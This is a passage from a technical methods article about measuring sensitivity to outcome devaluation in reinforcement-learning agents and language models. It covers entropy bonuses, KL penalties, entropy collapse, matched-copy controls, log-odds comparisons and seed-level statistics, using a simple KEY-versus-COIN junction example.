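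Real rats also don't choose from a list of two or three actions. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) acknowledge in a companion chapter, *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, that animals respond whenever they like and that experimenters usually count responses per minute. A rat can stop pressing and do something the model leaves out, so the lower limit of one half applies only to the simulated task.

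Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, simulated both tasks with a different rule for choosing between controllers. The simulated rat searches ahead only when the expected benefit is worth the time it takes. They used a β of 1, averaged 3,000 runs, and gave the devalued food a value of −1 to represent pairing it with poison. After 40 training trials with one lever, the rat pressed at most 60% of the time before devaluation. Afterwards it pressed 50% of the time, no more often than it went to the magazine. The rat was searching ahead throughout, so in this simulation even full adjustment to devaluation left five-sixths of the pressing in place.

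Both percentages make sense given the task. Going to the magazine too early delays the rat by only one step, since it can still press the lever and get the food. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Keramati and colleagues used, the exact value of pressing is 9.74 and that of going to the magazine first is 9.26. At a β of 1, this difference of just under 0.5 produces a pressing rate of 62%. The small difference explains the low rate better than the large absolute values that come with a discount factor close to 1, because adding the same amount to every value does not affect softmax choice. Keramati and colleagues attribute the rate to the large values, though they note that a higher β would have raised it. After devaluation, the rat could press and then leave the poisoned food alone, so pressing was worth no less than the alternative and the rat chose evenly between them.

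Devaluation had a much clearer effect when two levers were available at once, each delivering a different food. Even after 240 training trials, the rat pressed the devalued lever far less and the other lever more. In the one-lever task, the same amount of training had made pressing habitual, and it did not change immediately after devaluation. The second lever therefore kept the rat searching ahead and gave it a better option once it had adjusted.

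The two models differ on when a second action keeps an agent searching ahead. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, it does so only if the two actions have similar values, because a rat that already knows which action is better gains little from working out how much better. They report that the model of Daw and colleagues predicts that the agent stays sensitive to devaluation whether or not the values are similar, and they knew of no experiment that had tested unequal values. KEY and COIN have unequal values, 1 and 0.5, so after enough training, an agent built on the model of Keramati and colleagues could keep taking KEY at the junction out of habit. It would adjust if the coin were worth as much as the chest.

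## Entropy bonuses and penalties that keep a policy random

Agents that learn a policy directly have no epsilon or beta to set, so designers keep them random by training them with a bonus for unpredictable behaviour or a penalty for departing from an earlier policy. The agent learns to act somewhat randomly, so it still takes KEY now and then after it has fully adjusted to the devaluation. How often it does so depends on the size of the bonus or penalty and, if there is a penalty, on how often the earlier policy took KEY.

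### Policy entropy and the entropy bonus

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is in a given state:

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

A policy's entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action. It is highest when the agent chooses uniformly, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of actions. At the junction, which has four actions, this maximum is ln 4, or about 1.386.

Before devaluation, the softmax agent with a β of 5 takes KEY, COIN and the two idle actions with probabilities 0.913, 0.075, 0.006 and 0.006, which gives an entropy of 0.34. After full adjustment, COIN has a probability of 0.802 and the other three have 0.066 each. The entropy rises to 0.71 because COIN's value is only 0.5 above that of the idle actions, whereas KEY's was 1 above. An epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1 has an entropy of 0.35 both before and after, since devaluation changes only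 which action is most likely.

An entropy bonus adds H to the reward, multiplied by a weight α. For a single decision in which action a earns r(a), the agent maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a)r(a) + αH(π)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the best policy by comparing any candidate with a softmax over r/α:

π*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(b)/α)

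Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = α ln π*(a) + α ln Z. Putting this into J gives

J(π) = α ln Z − α Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π*(a)]

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π*, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So J is highest when π equals π*.

So α acts as a temperature, with β equal to 1/α. An α of 0.2 gives the same choices as a β of 5, including the 6.6% KEY rate after full adjustment. Those remaining KEY choices are part of the best policy under this objective. Always taking COIN would earn 0.5 in reward and no entropy bonus. The softmax policy earns 0.401 in reward plus a bonus of 0.143, for a total of 0.544.

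### Entropy in the loss and entropy in the return

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the policy's entropy to the training objective of their A3C agent to keep the agent from settling too early on a poor deterministic policy. They credited the idea to Williams and Peng (1991). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, optionally included the same term in the loss function of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, but left it out of their tests on simulated robots.

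An entropy term of this kind makes the policy more random in the states the agent visits, but doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where it can act randomly later. Maximum-entropy methods do, because they include the entropy of every later step in the return. An action's "soft" value is the expected reward plus α times the expected later entropy. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this value leaves out the current step's entropy, which enters only when the agent improves its policy. In soft actor-critic, the best-known method of this type, the actor learns to imitate a softmax over the soft values divided by α.

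The two approaches agree for a single decision but can give opposite results over an episode. In an example where the key leads through three open rooms before the chest, all four moves in each room are equally good for the agent, and every other action at the junction ends the episode. Choosing uniformly in the three rooms is worth 0.2 × 3 × 1.386, or 0.83, in bonuses. Once the chest is worthless, a maximum-entropy agent values KEY at 0.83 and COIN at 0.5, and takes KEY 82% of the time even though it has fully adjusted. An agent with the bonus in its loss values KEY at 0 and takes it 6.6% of the time. An experimenter could easily mistake the first result for a failure to adjust.

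Zhan and colleagues train one network to predict reward and another to predict later entropy. They do this to make learning more stable, but it would also help in a devaluation test, because the reward network alone would give KEY a value of 0.

The difference may be small in practice. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel compared the two approaches on Atari games over 320 million frames with an α of 0.01, and counting later entropy gave the same or possibly better scores. With an α this small and rewards like those at the junction, a fully adjusted agent with the optimal policy would almost never choose KEY (a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰), so any remaining KEY choices would come from incomplete training.

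### Tuning to a target entropy

The right α depends on the size of the rewards, and the rewards an agent collects change as it learns. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore let the program adjust α. The designer sets a target entropy, and the program raises α when the policy's average entropy is below the target and lowers it when the average is above.

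Suppose the target is 0.34, the junction agent's entropy before devaluation, and the agent makes no decisions elsewhere. If α were fixed at 0.2, an agent that fully adjusted to the devaluation would have an entropy of 0.71. The tuning rule instead lowers α to 0.137, which brings the entropy back to 0.34 and the KEY rate to 2.4%. The agent will stay exactly this random however little reward is at stake. If the coin's value also dropped to 0.05, a fixed α would give a KEY rate of 23%, but the tuning rule would cut α to 0.014 and keep the rate at 2.4%. More training would not lower the KEY rate either, because a more predictable policy would miss the entropy target.

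A high target leaves a much larger residual. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier suggestion to aim for 98% of the maximum entropy when actions come from a list. At the junction, that target would give a KEY rate of 34% before devaluation and 21% after full adjustment, so more than 60% of the responding would remain. Xu, Hu and colleagues found that the 98% target greatly underperforms in most environments because it leaves the policy close to random. Their method starts at the maximum and lowers the target in steps as the policy settles. It performed best in 8 of 24 environments, more than any of the fixed targets they tested (98%, 50% and 1%). With such a schedule, the residual KEY rate depends on when training stopped.

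The tuning rule from Haarnoja and colleagues constrains only the average randomness across states, so an agent can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best. Zhan and colleagues overstate the problem when they criticise the rule for demanding the same randomness in every state. But in a devaluation test, averaging makes the residual KEY rate at one junction depend partly on the rest of the maze. If the agent made half its decisions at a second junction where the chest still gave a reward of 1, α would settle at about 0.16 and the KEY rate at the first junction would be 3.8% instead of 2.4%.

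### When the formula applies

These figures describe an agent that has found the best policy for the new values, either by replanning with a model in which the chest is worth 0 or by retraining under the new reward. However, retraining in the full maze undermines the test by allowing the trial-and-error learning that withholding feedback is meant to prevent. The 6.6% is more useful as a benchmark for how much responding to expect from a fully adjusted agent.

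Researchers often test a frozen network, one whose parameters no longer change. The program does not compute the entropy bonus at test, so α has no further effect. The network's behavior depends only on its training and the input it now receives. If nothing in that input marks the chest as worthless, the network still takes KEY 91% of the time. If its training included red chests that gave no reward, it may have learned to skip keys when the chest is red, and its KEY rate could then be close to 6.6%. The formula does not predict how a frozen network will respond to a signal of devaluation that was absent from its training.

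Retraining can also fail to reach the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues warn that when a policy becomes nearly deterministic early, the scores that determine its probabilities saturate and are hard to unlearn. They also note that a separate policy network takes time to adjust to a change in temperature, while a policy computed directly from values changes immediately. The same lag could follow devaluation if the critic's value for KEY is already 0 but the actor still gives it a high probability.

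### The penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually want to keep it close to the model they started from. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this reference policy is usually a model already fine-tuned on example responses, and it preserves fluency and the habit of following instructions. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

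J(π) = Σ π(a)r(a) − α KL(π‖π_ref)

An action here can be a whole response. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for rewards based on human preferences and for those based on automatic checks of correctness. (Papers on language models often write the weight as β, but it works like α, so a larger weight makes reward count for less.)

The derivation needs only one extra factor. Let

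π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/α) / Z

with Z again making the probabilities add up to 1. Then r(a) = α ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + α ln Z. When this goes into J, the reference terms cancel and leave α ln Z − α KL(π‖π*), so π* is the best policy. If the reference is uniform, the penalty equals an entropy bonus apart from a constant.

Now suppose the junction agent's reference policy takes KEY 70% of the time and each other action 10%. With an α of 0.2, the optimum is:

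| Action | Reference probability | Before devaluation | Fully adjusted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEY | 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.330 |
| COIN | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.575 |
| Each idle action | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

After devaluation, KEY's weight is 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.7 and COIN's is 0.1 × exp(2.5) = 1.22. The two idle actions add 0.1 each, for a total of 2.12, so the probability of choosing KEY is 0.7/2.12 = 0.33. The log-odds of KEY over COIN fall by 5, as they do under the entropy bonus, but they are ln 7 (1.95) higher than under the bonus both before and after devaluation.

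Residual responding now returns to the reference policy's action probabilities, whereas an entropy bonus would return it to uniform chance. If the coin became worthless too, the KEY rate would be 70% rather than 25%. An ordinary softmax agent that has fully adjusted takes KEY exactly as often as each idle action, but a fully adjusted agent here takes it seven times as often. An experimenter who expected equal rates would infer a retained value of 0.2 × ln 7, or 0.39, which is more than the partly adjusted agent's 0.3. Running the reference model on the same task would reveal the mistake, because it has the same sevenfold preference.

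The size of the floor depends heavily on α. With an α of 1, full adjustment lowers KEY only from 84% to 66%, while with an α of 0.05 the final rate is about 0.03%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with a weight of 0, the objective does not include the base model.

Some developers update the reference during training, as Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* when training models to reason more briefly. Updating the reference changes how far the rate of a devalued action can fall. If the reference took KEY 98.7% of the time, one full round of optimisation after devaluation lowers the rate only to 87%. If each new optimum becomes the next reference, a second round lowers it to 36% and a third to 4.5%. An experimenter would need to know which model served as the reference, and how often it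 changed, before calling 87% a failure to adjust.

The program may not apply the penalty its developers intended. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that some ways of coding the penalty as a loss do not produce the intended gradient, even on average. For models trained with those losses, the formula may give the wrong floor.

### Entropy collapse in language models

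Language models often lose most of their randomness during training, although in theory a penalised model could keep a good deal of it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that under common algorithms, entropy usually drops early and continues towards zero. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.) *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring. For a choice between two options, with entropy measured in natural logarithms, this is equivalent to taking the rarer option just under 5% of the time at first and 1.3% by the end.

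A collapsed model makes few accidental choices, so if it keeps taking KEY after devaluation, chance is a poor explanation. However, the reported entropy may not describe that decision. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines policy entropy as an average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's responses. A model that wrote 99 predictable tokens and then chose between KEY and COIN with equal probability would have an average entropy of only 0.007. The experimenter should look at the entropy of the token that determines the action.

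Collapse can also stop a model from adjusting when it trains again. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. If KEY has a probability of 0.999, a group of eight responses will all choose KEY 99% of the time. Once the chest is worthless, all eight earn 0, so none scores above the average and the reward produces no update. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar stall in ordinary training, where test scores under GRPO levelled off at about the step when entropy ran out. A high KEY rate after retraining may therefore mean that the model almost never tried the coin.

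*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which the algorithm reinforces because the result beat expectations. Reducing their weight in the loss slows the collapse, which would leave COIN more likely to be sampled at the junction after devaluation. The paper also finds that models with more severe collapse are more miscalibrated, and that entropy does not reliably predict performance on most benchmarks.

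Findings on the plain entropy bonus conflict. For Skywork's reasoning models, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave better test results. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that a fixed weight is not enough. In the experiments of *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, a plain bonus made entropy fluctuate drastically after about 175 steps, while an adaptive weight kept it stable. When entropy fluctuates like this, checkpoints saved a few steps apart could show quite different residual KEY rates, so an experimenter should test several.

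Other measures change how training proceeds without changing the objective. PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that clipping bounds the change in entropy, and that the modified clipping in the later algorithms DAPO and GSPO helps preserve entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher, which gives rare tokens more room to gain probability, prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. It also warns that too much entropy can obscure the learning signal. *STARE* (2026) reports that sampling responses at a higher temperature only delays collapse. None of these measures sets a minimum level of randomness that an experimenter could calculate from α, so the experimenter has to measure the residual expected of a fully adjusted agent,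 for example on a copy retrained with the chest worthless from the start.

A model should become more predictable as it finds what works, so *Long-MDR* (2026) diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. The remedy is to return to a copy saved before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The retrained model is likely to choose more randomly than the collapsed one, so a difference in their KEY rates would be weak evidence of how much either model values keys.

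The reference penalty also helps against collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the diversity of a model's responses keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy in training. However, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) finds that models trained with the usual form of the penalty still ended up with a single style of solution. At the exact optimum, two equally rewarded solutions keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, however small the penalty's weight. So either the styles had earned different rewards, or training had not reached the optimum. In the second case, the calculated floor of 33% could be too high for a real model.

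Swapping the two policies in the divergence, to KL(π_ref‖π), preserved several styles in the same experiments. This version heavily penalises a model for almost never doing something the reference often does. At the junction, with an α of 0.05, a fully adjusted agent would still take KEY about 7% of the time, compared with 0.03% under the usual penalty.

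## How random choice can look like sensitivity to devaluation

An agent can take a devalued action less often because its choices have become more random. Suppose the softmax agent at the junction has a β of 5 in training and 1 at test, but still values KEY at 1. Its KEY rate falls from 0.913 to 0.427, and its COIN rate rises from 0.075 to 0.259. An experimenter who recorded only these two actions would see choices moving away from the worthless outcome and towards the one that kept its value.

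| Agent | KEY | COIN | Each idle action |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, β = 5 | 0.913 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| Unadjusted at test, β = 1 | 0.427 | 0.259 | 0.157 |
| Fully adjusted at test, β = 5 | 0.066 | 0.802 | 0.066 |
| Fully adjusted at test, β = 1 | 0.215 | 0.355 | 0.215 |

A lower β brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order, so the unadjusted agent still prefers KEY. A fully adjusted agent prefers COIN at either β. A reversal in preference is therefore evidence that something other than β changed. The absence of a reversal is only weak evidence that the agent did not adjust, because an agent whose KEY value had fallen to 0.6 would still prefer KEY.

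That agent is the hardest to tell from the flattened one. At a β of 5, a fall in KEY's value from 1 to 0.6 lowers the log-odds of KEY over COIN from 2.5 to 0.5, exactly as the change in β does. Comparing COIN with the idle actions distinguishes the two cases. The agent still takes COIN 12 times as often as each idle action after the real loss of value, but only 1.6 times as often after the change in β.

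### Why choices become more random at test

An exploration schedule may restart without the experimenter noticing. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, the DQN agent by default lowers epsilon from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first tenth of a training call (*Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*). Each new call resets the step counter and restarts the schedule unless the user asks otherwise (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.base_class*).

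If the devaluation phase is a second call of 100,000 steps, epsilon jumps back to 1.0 and takes 10,000 steps to fall to 0.05, averaging 0.525 along the way. During those steps, an agent with unchanged values would take KEY 61% of the time, down from 96% at the end of training. The forum thread *Resuming from checkpoint with DQN and epsilon greedy* describes a similar problem in Ray, another library. When a user restarted a saved DQN run, epsilon was back at 1 and performance collapsed. A reply confirmed that this was a bug.

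The sampling setting can also differ between phases. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* warns that A2C and PPO agents choose actions randomly by default, and recommends turning this off for evaluation. If an experimenter turned it off for the baseline but forgot to do so after devaluation, the KEY rate of an unadjusted agent would fall from 100% to 91% with a β of 5, or to 43% with a β of 1.

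For a language model that names its action in a single token, raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 divides the log-odds by five, just as lowering β from 5 to 1 does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) always used the most probable token on its main benchmark, while *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) used a sampling temperature of 0.7. Because settings vary between papers, a baseline from one laboratory may be a poor match for a test in another.

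Further training with an entropy bonus is a third cause of random choice, and devaluation can strengthen its effect. When the chest gives no reward during a training phase and the agent can earn none elsewhere, the bonus is all that is left to maximise, so the best policy is to choose every action with equal probability. Because the network uses the same parameters in many situations, its choices at the junction may also become more random. Jin and colleagues note that the bonus favours unlikely tokens whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

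The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, reports that with the same bonus weight, entropy fell in training on mathematics alone but exploded in training on mathematics and code. *What Broke & Why* argues that no fixed weight is stable, since one that balances at step 50 may be too weak by step 200 or too strong by step 400. Entropy can even rise without a bonus. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), it rose when a mathematics model trained on random rewards without clipping. The paper's theory predicts that this can happen when the starting policy is already skewed, as it is in an agent that takes KEY 91% of the time.

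Finally, the signal of devaluation may be unfamiliar to the agent. If worthless chests are red and the agent has never seen a red chest, it may choose more randomly because the input is new. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposed using high policy entropy to detect unfamiliar states, hypothesizing that training makes an agent's choices predictable only in the states it encounters.

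*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) suggests why this might happen. As inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards the best constant guess it could make without seeing any input. For an agent, that guess need not be uniform across actions. If KEY is a left turn and 40% of the moves in training were left turns, the KEY rate might drift towards 40%. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that other networks give increasingly extreme outputs instead, so an experimenter can't assume this drift will occur. It considers the drift more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible, middling output raises less suspicion. A moderate KEY rate after devaluation is an output of this kind.

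### An identical copy and a second action

A trained program can be copied exactly, which gives the experimenter a control that no animal study has. Schulz and Scheuber's baseline is an identical copy, run under the same conditions, that did not go through the history under study. For a devaluation test, the experimenter copies the agent, makes the chest worthless for only one of the two, and tests both with the same action rule. If β has dropped to 1 in both and neither has adjusted, both take KEY 42.7% of the time and the apparent sensitivity disappears.

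The copy must also undergo any other changes that came with the devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber recommend the same number of training steps on neutral data. But if training includes an entropy bonus, a copy that trains with the chest still worth 1 keeps an incentive to act predictably that the devalued agent has lost. Making an outcome unrelated to keys worthless for the copy would be a closer match. If a red chest signals the devaluation, the copy should see something equally strange but unrelated to the chest, such as a red wall.

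Schulz and Scheuber add that if training continues after the copying, the two agents should share the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience. This is easy to get wrong because Stable-Baselines3 save files include the optimiser's statistics but, by default, leave out the replay buffer, which holds past experience. An agent loaded from such a file would not learn identically to the original still in memory.

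Animal experimenters instead use a separate group for comparison. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, one group of rats received pellets paired with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and another received the pellets and the drug separately. Responding to a cue associated with the pellets soon died out in both groups. The unpaired rats responded more than the paired rats only in the first two trials, so the fall in responding over the whole session was weak evidence of sensitivity to devaluation.

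The other control is to give the same agent a second action whose outcome keeps its value. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* illustrates this control. Rats ate their fill of one of two foods, then had access to the lever for each. In two contexts they pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but in a context they associated with junk food they pressed both levers about equally. Total pressing did not differ between the contexts, so only comparing the levers revealed the effect.

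The same comparison works in people. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, 58 participants made an average of 261 responses for the devalued outcome and 354 for the other. Their pleasantness ratings fell only for the devalued outcome, which confirmed that the procedure had worked. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* included both a neutral and a valued outcome, and its 14 participants significantly reduced their choices only for the devalued one. Directly testing the difference between the changes gives stronger evidence than this pattern, because a significant fall and a non-significant one may be nearly the same size.

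At the junction, COIN is an awkward control because it competes with KEY. The action probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of KEY must raise that of another action. A second junction with a coin and three idle actions avoids this problem. If β falls from 5 to 1, the agent's COIN rate there drops from 80% to 35%, even though the coin's value hasn't changed.

### Comparing changes in log-odds

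To combine the measurements, let L be the log-odds of KEY over COIN, which is β times the gap between their values. The experimenter subtracts the copy's change from the devalued agent's change:

D = [L(devalued, after) − L(devalued, before)] − [L(copy, after) − L(copy, before)]

Suppose β falls from 5 to 1 in every agent:

| Agent | L before | L after | Change | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without devaluation | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 | |
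| Devalued but unadjusted | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Devalued and fully adjusted | 2.5 | −0.5 | −3 | −1 |

The shared change of −2 cancels, leaving the loss of value times the β used at test. The same full adjustment would give a D of −5 if β had stayed at 5. A small D may therefore mean that the agent adjusted little or that its choices at test were very random. If the two agents are exact copies, their "before" terms are equal, and comparing them after devaluation is enough. The full formula matters when the agents start from different baselines, as separately trained networks usually do.

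Different baselines are also where raw rates mislead. Suppose an agent with a β of 5 loses 0.16 of its value for KEY, and the experimenter measures the effect at two junctions with different coins:

| Value of coin | KEY rate before | KEY rate after | Difference | Ratio | Change in log-odds of KEY over all other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 90% | 80% | −10 points | 0.89 | −0.8 |
| 1.44 | 10% | 4.7% | −5 points | 0.48 | −0.8 |

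The agent appears twice as sensitive to devaluation at the first junction if sensitivity is measured by the difference in choice probabilities, but far more sensitive at the second if it is measured by their ratio. The loss of value is the same at both junctions, and of the three measures, only the change in log-odds is also the same at both.

Statisticians call a difference between two changes an interaction. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines interactions separately for differences, log probabilities and log-odds, and an interaction on one scale may be absent on another. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if changing the scale can make it disappear, and notes that an interaction is never removable if the effect reverses direction. It suggests the log-odds scale for yes-or-no data but puts ease of interpretation first. Log-odds are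 also easy to interpret for a softmax agent, because equal losses of value produce equal falls in log-odds.

The choice of scale affects animal studies too. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* scored rats' responses as a proportion of baseline in a rich component, where rewards came often, and a lean one. Even rats whose food had kept its value lost a larger share of their responding in the lean component, so devaluation may not have caused the same pattern in the devalued rats. The size of the devaluation effect also differed between the components, but a logarithmic scale might shrink or remove that difference.

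Low baselines are another difficulty because a rarely used action has little room to fall. *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex* examined this problem because its mice pressed a novel lever less than a trained one, and reported no significant relation between press rates and the size of the devaluation effect. With only 11 mice, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. For the trained lever, the response rate late in training accounted for 25% of the variation in the effect and was still not significant.

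### When a second action does not cancel a change in β

Even with log-odds, a control can fail to correct for a change in β, because a fall in β reduces a strong preference more than a weak one. When β falls from 5 to 1, KEY's log-odds over an idle action fall from 5 to 1, a change of −4, while COIN's fall from 2.5 to 0.5, a change of −2. Subtracting COIN's change from KEY's leaves −2, which looks like sensitivity to devaluation although no value has changed.

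One remedy is to use a control outcome worth as much as the chest was before devaluation. Both actions then lose 4, so the difference between their losses is 0. Another is to divide KEY's log-odds by COIN's. Each is β times a value gap, so β cancels. The ratio is 2 before and after the change in β, but would fall to 1.2 if KEY's value dropped to 0.6. Estimating the ratio takes a lot of data, because an agent with a β of 5 makes only about 12 idle choices in 1,000 decisions.

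Comparing the agent with its identical copy cancels the effect of a change in β only if β changed by the same amount in both. If the devaluation phase made just one of them more random, the experimenter also needs a matched second action. For epsilon-greedy agents, the experimenter should instead correct each rate for the epsilon in use when it was measured.

### Sampling error in small tests

Chance alone can produce an apparent drop. Suppose an agent takes KEY with a probability of 0.6 both before and after devaluation, and the experimenter records 20 choices each time. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

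√(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.155

A drop of 0.2, from 12 KEY choices out of 20 to 8, is only 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone produces a drop at least this large in about 13% of such tests. The experimenter would need almost 100 choices per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 0.6 to 0.4 at the 5% level.

Controls add noise of their own. With 20 choices in each of the four cells of D and a true rate of 0.6 in all of them, the standard error of a difference of differences is 0.22 for raw rates. For the log-odds of KEY against everything else it is about 0.9, nearly as large as the effect of full adjustment at a β of 1. Extreme rates can also make the log-odds infinite. An agent with a KEY rate of 0.913 will choose KEY 20 times out of 20 in about one test in six. Analysts often add half a choice to each count to avoid this, but with so few choices the correction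 strongly affects the result. Reading the probabilities directly from the policy, where possible, removes the sampling error.

A non-significant interaction in a small test does not show that two agents are equally sensitive. *The evaluation of devaluation* found no significant difference in sensitivity between people with minimal training and people with extensive training, but its Bayesian analysis favoured the model without a difference by a factor of only 1.6, which is weak evidence.

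### Repeated episodes and independently trained networks

Testing one network for more episodes reduces the sampling error for that network, but it cannot show how another network from the same training procedure would behave. The random seed sets a network's starting parameters and often the order or content of its training, so it can change what the agent learns to prefer.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and then offered each a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem. In a batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow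 line while still navigating well. If an experimenter devalued an outcome for one network and used a separately trained network as the control, a difference in preference like these could be mistaken for sensitivity to devaluation.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating repeated observations of one unit as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one network simulation, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. It recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with ten training seeds, and does not count successive checkpoints of a run as independent either.

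Suppose one training procedure produces networks whose KEY rates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Sampling ten thousand decisions from one network gives that network's rate to within about 0.005, but its rate typically differs from the average by 0.2. Sampling a hundred decisions from each of ten networks gives the average with a standard error of 0.065, using a tenth as many decisions.

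*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) reports scores for three networks that each played 10,240 episodes of Craftax, a survival game. Their average scores were 46.9, 47.1 and 46.1, each with a standard error of about 0.19. The standard deviation across the three averages was 0.57. The overall mean would have a standard error of about 0.11 if all the episodes were pooled as if they were independent, but 0.33 if the three networks were treated as the units.

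Kirouane and Petrocheilos found an even larger effect when they fine-tuned a language model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-item test. With that much variation, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per condition, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Another measure, whether the models reasoned in Greek when they should, hardly varied, and all three did so. The number of networks a devaluation test needs therefore depends on how much KEY preference varies between seeds, which a pilot study can estimate.

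Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds for two common tests, and warn that the usual calculations can be wrong when the data violate the tests' assumptions. For example, two good runs and one collapse hardly look normally distributed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting individual runs, because a confidence interval for the mean does not show how much the agents differ. An average KEY rate of 0.5 could come from ten networks that each take KEY half the time, or from five that always take it and five that never do.

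Resampling the same network takes less compute than retraining, and *SHARD* (2026) resampled when retraining was too expensive. It generated five sets of responses from fixed models and found little variation, but acknowledged that this was no substitute for retraining with several seeds. Resampling is enough for questions about one particular network, such as an agent already in use. Testing a claim about what a training method produces requires training several networks.

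The experimenter can learn more from the same number of networks by making an identical copy of each one, devaluing the outcome for one member of the pair, and analysing a single difference per pair. Ten networks then give ten differences, however many episodes each one plays, and a network's initial preference for keys no longer counts as an effect of devaluation. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses the same design in another setting, taking paired differences within each seed and treating the seed as the unit of analysis.

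## Testing the most probable action or sampling from the policy

In a devaluation test, the experimenter must choose how to turn the agent's values or probabilities into actions. Greedy evaluation, also called argmax, always takes the highest-valued or most probable action, while sampled evaluation draws each action at random from the policy. The same network can look completely sensitive to devaluation under greedy evaluation but only partly sensitive under sampling. In one set of video games, some networks scored well above chance with sampling but below chance with greedy evaluation.

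### What each rule can detect

The table shows how often a softmax agent with a β of 5 takes KEY at the junction as KEY's value falls and COIN's stays at 0.5.

| Value of KEY | KEY rate, greedy | KEY rate, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91.3% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 58.6% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 47.5% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 45.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 24.0% |
| 0 | 0% | 6.6% |

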